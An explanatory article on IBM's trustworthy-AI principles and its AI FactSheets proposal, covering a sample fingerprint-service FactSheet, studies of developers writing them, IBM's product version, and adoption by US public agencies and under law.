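IBM later settled on five properties: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. Dobrin and Montgomery, then IBM's chief AI officer and chief privacy officer, listed them as focus areas in a post written after April 2021. IBM's definition of transparency includes much of what lineage had covered, including FactSheets, as well as what data a system collects and who can see it. IBM also added privacy, which means that a system should collect as little personal data as possible and let people choose how others use it.

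Other versions of the list also differ. In *Accelerating the Path Towards AI Transparency*, Mojsilović and Francesca Rossi include human agency in what companies should consider, and IBM's *What is trustworthy AI?* lists eight principles. These changes matter because the argument is that one missing property is enough to lose people's trust. For example, a system could have satisfied all four pillars of 2018 while its owner sold users' medical records to advertisers.

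Mojsilović told Communications of the ACM that searching many image libraries for pictures of researchers returns a lot of white men in white coats. The magazine traced this to the labels people attach to images. In 2019 she spoke about AI for social good at Innotribe, the innovation programme of the payments network Swift, according to The Innovator. In 2021 she spoke at IBM's *How trustworthy is your AI?*, a session that dealt more with how companies should manage AI than with the properties of a single system.

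The five properties still head IBM Research's *Trustworthy AI* page, but much of the recent work listed there is about language models and agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence). Papers from 2026 cover estimating a language model's uncertainty, correcting errors in groups of agents, and testing whether image generators can be manipulated. Most of this work fits best under robustness, if the term includes more than resistance to attack. None of the six publications listed has fairness in its title, though that is a small sample. An article on a transparent supply chain for AI is closer to the older idea of lineage.

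IBM has therefore kept the list, but its older measures are hard to apply to the new systems. The disparate impact ratio needs a clear favourable outcome, such as an approved loan. If a chatbot gives women and men different advice about borrowing, somebody must decide which advice is better before anyone can calculate a ratio.

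## FactSheets: a supplier's statement about an AI service

Customers can compare AI services on fairness or accuracy only if suppliers tell them how the services performed in tests. In 2018 there was no standard way to report these results. In August of that year, Mojsilović and six colleagues at IBM proposed that suppliers publish FactSheets. Arnold and 12 colleagues, including Mojsilović, expanded the proposal.

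### What goes into a FactSheet

The proposal is modeled on the *supplier's declaration of conformity*, which companies in telecommunications, transport and other industries use to state in writing that a product meets certain requirements. The supplier usually tests the product itself, whereas certification requires testing by a third party. In the United States, many consumer products need only the supplier's declaration, but children's products must be tested by an approved laboratory.

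Such a declaration needs a standard for the product to meet, and AI had few such standards. A FactSheet is therefore more like a long questionnaire. Arnold and colleagues expected that suppliers would later be able to cite standard tests instead of describing their own.

Other researchers had similar ideas around the same time. A *datasheet for a dataset* describes one collection of data, including where it came from and what biases it may contain. A *model card*, the subject of *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), describes what one trained model is for and how well it performs in different conditions.

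A FactSheet describes the finished service, which may combine several models. A service that translates speech, for example, may use one model to recognise the words, another to translate them and another to speak the result. If the first model transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the service will give the wrong number even if the translation model makes no mistakes. The customer is often a software developer who knows less about machine learning than the data scientists who built the service, and so needs more explanation.

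The questions fall into five groups. The paper includes a sample FactSheet for an invented fingerprint service, which gives answers like these:

| Group | Example of a question | Answer for the fingerprint service |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | What is the output for? | Controlling access to call centres |
| Basic performance | What were the test results? | An equal error rate of 3.7%, and 0.44 seconds per match |
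| Safety | Do you know of any bias? | Worse results for children and manual workers |
| Security | Did you test the service against attacks? | Yes, it withstood two kinds |
| Lineage | How did you train the models? | "Proprietary" |

A supplier can add results to a FactSheet but can't remove them, so it can't delete an embarrassing result after a customer complains. Any change to the service calls for a new version. However, the supplier doesn't have to publish the embarrassing result in the first place, and "Proprietary" is an acceptable answer to any question.

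### The fingerprint example

The imaginary supplier, Raj Kumar Biometrics Services, sells to companies that make electronic locks. An employee types a seven-digit number and touches a sensor. The lock sends the number and fingerprint to the service, which compares the fingerprint with the one on file for that number and reports whether they match.

Programs of this kind usually give each comparison a similarity score and accept it if the score reaches a threshold, t. They can make two kinds of error:

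false match rate(t) = impostors accepted / all impostors who try

false non-match rate(t) = genuine users rejected / all genuine users who try

A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the lock admits 3.7% of impostors and rejects 3.7% of genuine users. If the lock may admit up to 1% of impostors, it will reject 6.0% of genuine users. If it must admit none of the impostors in the test, it will reject 12.4%. At a call centre where 500 employees each try the door once in the morning, the strictest setting would turn away about 62 of them, compared with 30 at the 1% setting.

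The supplier never states which threshold the service uses, so a buyer can't tell which of these figures to expect. The supplier also lists six measures but reports only five results, leaving out the rejection rate when the lock admits at most one impostor in 1,000. This is probably an oversight in an invented example, but a buyer could easily miss a deliberate omission in a form this long.

Buyers can check some of the answers. The test images come from a public database, so anyone with access to the service could run the same test. The supplier also trained its model on images from that database. It states that it kept the test images separate, but repeating the test would not show whether any of them were in the training data.

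The answers about safety are the most useful to a buyer. The supplier admits that the service works less well for children and for people who have done manual labour, that it can't work for people without fingerprints, and that none of these people has any means of redress. But in a later answer it reports no systematic differences between groups. It had tested the service only on its own employees and other office workers in the building, who varied in age, sex and skin tone but probably included few manual workers. A factory owner who read both answers would know to test the lock on the factory's own staff before buying it.

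### Writing FactSheets for real models

Developers found the questionnaire hard to complete. In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, a 2019 paper that Mojsilović co-wrote, Hind, Houde and colleagues gave nine developers a version with 39 questions. Six of them later tried a version with ten questions and still found it difficult and slow.

Developers had often forgotten what they had done. In one case, it took several hours over two days to reconstruct how a data scientist had transformed a table of just 1,000 rows. Most assumed that bias was not an issue for their model, even when further questions showed that it might be. A supplier can therefore be wrong about fairness in a FactSheet without intending to mislead. The developers also struggled to guess who would read the document and what that reader would need to know.

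Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, which Mojsilović also co-wrote, tried to solve this last problem with a method in seven steps:

1. A small team interviews the people who will read the FactSheet.
2. It interviews the people who know the facts.
3. It writes a template, which is a list of questions.
4. It fills in the template as a trial run.
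5. The people who built, tested and run the model complete it properly.
6. Readers point out what is missing or unclear.
7. The team writes further templates for other readers.

The researchers had documented nearly two dozen models, for tasks ranging from language translation to forecasting crop yields. Their main lesson was that "one size does not fit all". One of their examples is a free IBM model that detects 80 kinds of object in photographs. A developer considering it mainly needs to know what it does, how accurate it is and when it fails. If a city used the model to sort residents' photographs of graffiti and broken glass, the city's ethics board would want to know about privacy. It would also want to know whether damage is harder to detect on crowded streets, because wealthier, less crowded areas might then get more repairs.

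Tailored templates suit each reader better but make it harder to compare suppliers. Food labels are easy to compare because they all list the same things. The researchers thought standard forms would eventually emerge for some purposes.

IBM put the method and a collection of examples on a public website, AI FactSheets 360, in 2020. A healthcare organisation then used the method for four models. For *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022), Piorkowski, Richards and Hind interviewed 16 people who had written or read the resulting FactSheets. Each writer spent 6 to 24 hours on a FactSheet. One skipped the interviews with readers to save time, and the team then had to rewrite much of the document. *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* describes earlier trials in three IBM teams, where the work also took up to 24 hours, about half of it spent on readers'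 feedback.

Nine of the ten readers in the healthcare study preferred the FactSheet to their earlier documentation, but a business analyst who understood roughly what the scores measured could not tell which scores were good. The evidence is limited because the readers covered only two models and IBM's researchers were assessing their own method. The readers were also colleagues of the writers or people who dealt with customers, and colleagues have less reason to hide a model's faults from each other than a seller does from a buyer.

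### FactSheets as an IBM product

Dobrin (2020) announced on 9 December that IBM would build FactSheets into Watson Studio, its software for developing models, during 2021. A company would choose what to record, and the software would capture many of the facts while developers worked and produce reports for different readers. This should help with details that developers might otherwise forget, but it can't help with questions that need human judgement, such as which uses of a model would be harmful.

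According to IBM's *AI Factsheets for Cloud Pak for Data*, the tool was once part of a data catalogue and then became an independent service. It is now part of watsonx.governance, IBM's software for keeping track of a company's AI systems. IBM's *AI Factsheets* states that IBM no longer supports the tool as a standalone product.

In watsonx.governance, a company creates an entry for each business problem it wants to solve with AI and can give the entry a risk level. Staff then update the entry's status, for instance from "Development in progress" to "AI asset approved" and eventually "Decommissioned", according to IBM's *Creating and managing AI use cases*. Each model has a factsheet on its purpose, data and history, which staff can export as a PDF.

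The FactSheet proposed in 2018 was meant for customers choosing between services, while the product mainly keeps records for the company that owns the models. These records support lineage by making later audits easier, but customers learn nothing from them unless the company shares them.

### The bet on market pressure

In her August 2018 post, quoted by VentureBeat, Mojsilović compared FactSheets to "nutrition labels for foods or information sheets for appliances". She thought suppliers who published them voluntarily could gain an advantage over competitors, as makers of efficient appliances do from the Energy Star label. IBM reused her sentence about nutrition labels almost word for word when it announced the product.

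An economic argument for FactSheets is that buyers who cannot tell good services from bad ones will not pay extra for the good ones. The better suppliers may then give up, leaving behind a "market for lemons". A FactSheet would let good suppliers show their quality. Arnold and colleagues expected competitors to follow until FactSheets became a requirement in practice. They also expected companies that built on other firms' services to demand FactSheets from those firms, much as retailers make demands of their suppliers.

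The Next Web's *Why IBM’s AI Fact Sheets should be the industry standard* (2020) supported the plan and argued that without it, the model with the best marketing team would probably win. Dobrin cited a survey in which 84% of AI professionals agreed that consumers were more likely to choose services from transparent companies. But IBM had commissioned the survey, which did not ask consumers themselves.

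The argument works only if a false or vague FactSheet harms the supplier. Otherwise, a bad supplier can make its FactSheet look as attractive as a good supplier's. Energy Star is an awkward comparison because in 2010 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, obtained the label for several invented products, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. Since 2011 the programme has required third-party certification.

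Arnold and colleagues acknowledged a related objection, that self-regulation by industry should not stand in the way of law, but did not answer it directly. They argued that FactSheets should start as voluntary because nobody had yet settled what they should contain, and that compulsory outside checks might stifle a young industry. They also argued that if each measure had a precise definition, customers could repeat the tests themselves and would not need a third party. They thought certification might come later, but probably only for the highest-stakes services, regulated business processes and the public sector.

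The reply about repeating tests is convincing for accuracy or speed, but much less so for where training data came from or whether people consented to its use, because a customer can't learn either by using the service. Hind and colleagues left open whether companies' reports of their own facts were enough.

In a 2020 policy post, Rossi and Mojsilović wrote that a FactSheet was not meant to explain every technical detail or disclose proprietary information. They asked governments to coordinate good practice internationally, build consensus on documentation standards with industry and others, and explain how transparency tools could help regulators protect the public. They also wanted any regulation to recognise that developers and consumers need different information. They did not ask for a law requiring companies to publish FactSheets.

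Later that year, Mojsilović said that FactSheets would make it easier for governments to create and enforce requirements for AI, as Vizard (2020) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Advances Top IBM News*.

### Who publishes FactSheets now

Outside IBM, FactSheets have spread furthest among American public agencies. Staff in San José, California, had found companies hesitant to answer questions about privacy and their use of data, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. They learned that other agencies had the same problem, and in November 2023 about 50 agencies held the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition. The coalition published a FactSheet for vendors in March 2024, when it had more than 150 member agencies (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). By August 2025 it had over 850, by its own count.

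A footnote in the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems* describes the form as "heavily inspired" by IBM's project, and most of its headings match IBM's. The coalition added questions about updates, local regulations and how staff can override the system. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* includes the same credit to IBM. The State Bar of California also uses the name for its *Vendor AI FactSheet* (2026), on which vendors state whether they use AI in their products or to process the State Bar's data.

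San José's review of LYT.transit, a system meant to speed up buses, shows how an agency can use a FactSheet well. The city published the vendor's answers together with its own assessment. It approved the system partly because bus journeys had become shorter, a change it could measure without relying on the vendor. It also recommended that staff continue to monitor travel times.

Even the coalition's own sample FactSheet, written for an imaginary company's sound-classification system, contains a poor answer. When asked how the city can report bias or poor performance, the company answers that its web portal shows the system's "impact on transit performance". This doesn't explain how to report anything, and somebody seems to have copied it from a form about buses.

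In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in real FactSheets. They examined 39 that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Agencies wanted to assess risks before buying, while vendors often treated the form as marketing or a low-risk obligation. Vendors also worried about legal risk and helping competitors. Their answers often lacked the detail agencies needed about design, testing and governance. The coalition mainly checked the forms for completeness, not accuracy.

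Kuehnert and colleagues still found FactSheets useful for starting conversations between agencies and vendors, and recommended combining them with tests or outside evaluation. None of the vendors they interviewed had more than 200 employees, so the findings may not apply to the largest AI companies.

Market pressure has therefore worked only partly as hoped. Buyers did start to demand FactSheets, but only when hundreds of public agencies acted together. Some agencies made the form a condition of doing business, and vendors also have to complete one to join the coalition. Vendors have faced less pressure to give good answers, because many agencies lack the expertise to recognise them.

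### What the law requires

Some governments now require documentation by law. In San Francisco, city departments and their vendors must answer 22 standard questions about the AI that departments use, according to the city's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*. The rule excludes systems that departments use only for internal administration or cybersecurity.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring suppliers of high-risk systems to document the systems' main design choices. Suppliers must keep this technical documentation ready for regulators but do not have to publish it. They must also provide instructions covering accuracy and known risks to the organisations that use their systems. These instructions are closer to a FactSheet than the technical documentation is.

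These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the supplier of the fingerprint locks would probably be exempt, because the Act's list of high-risk biometric uses leaves out systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be.
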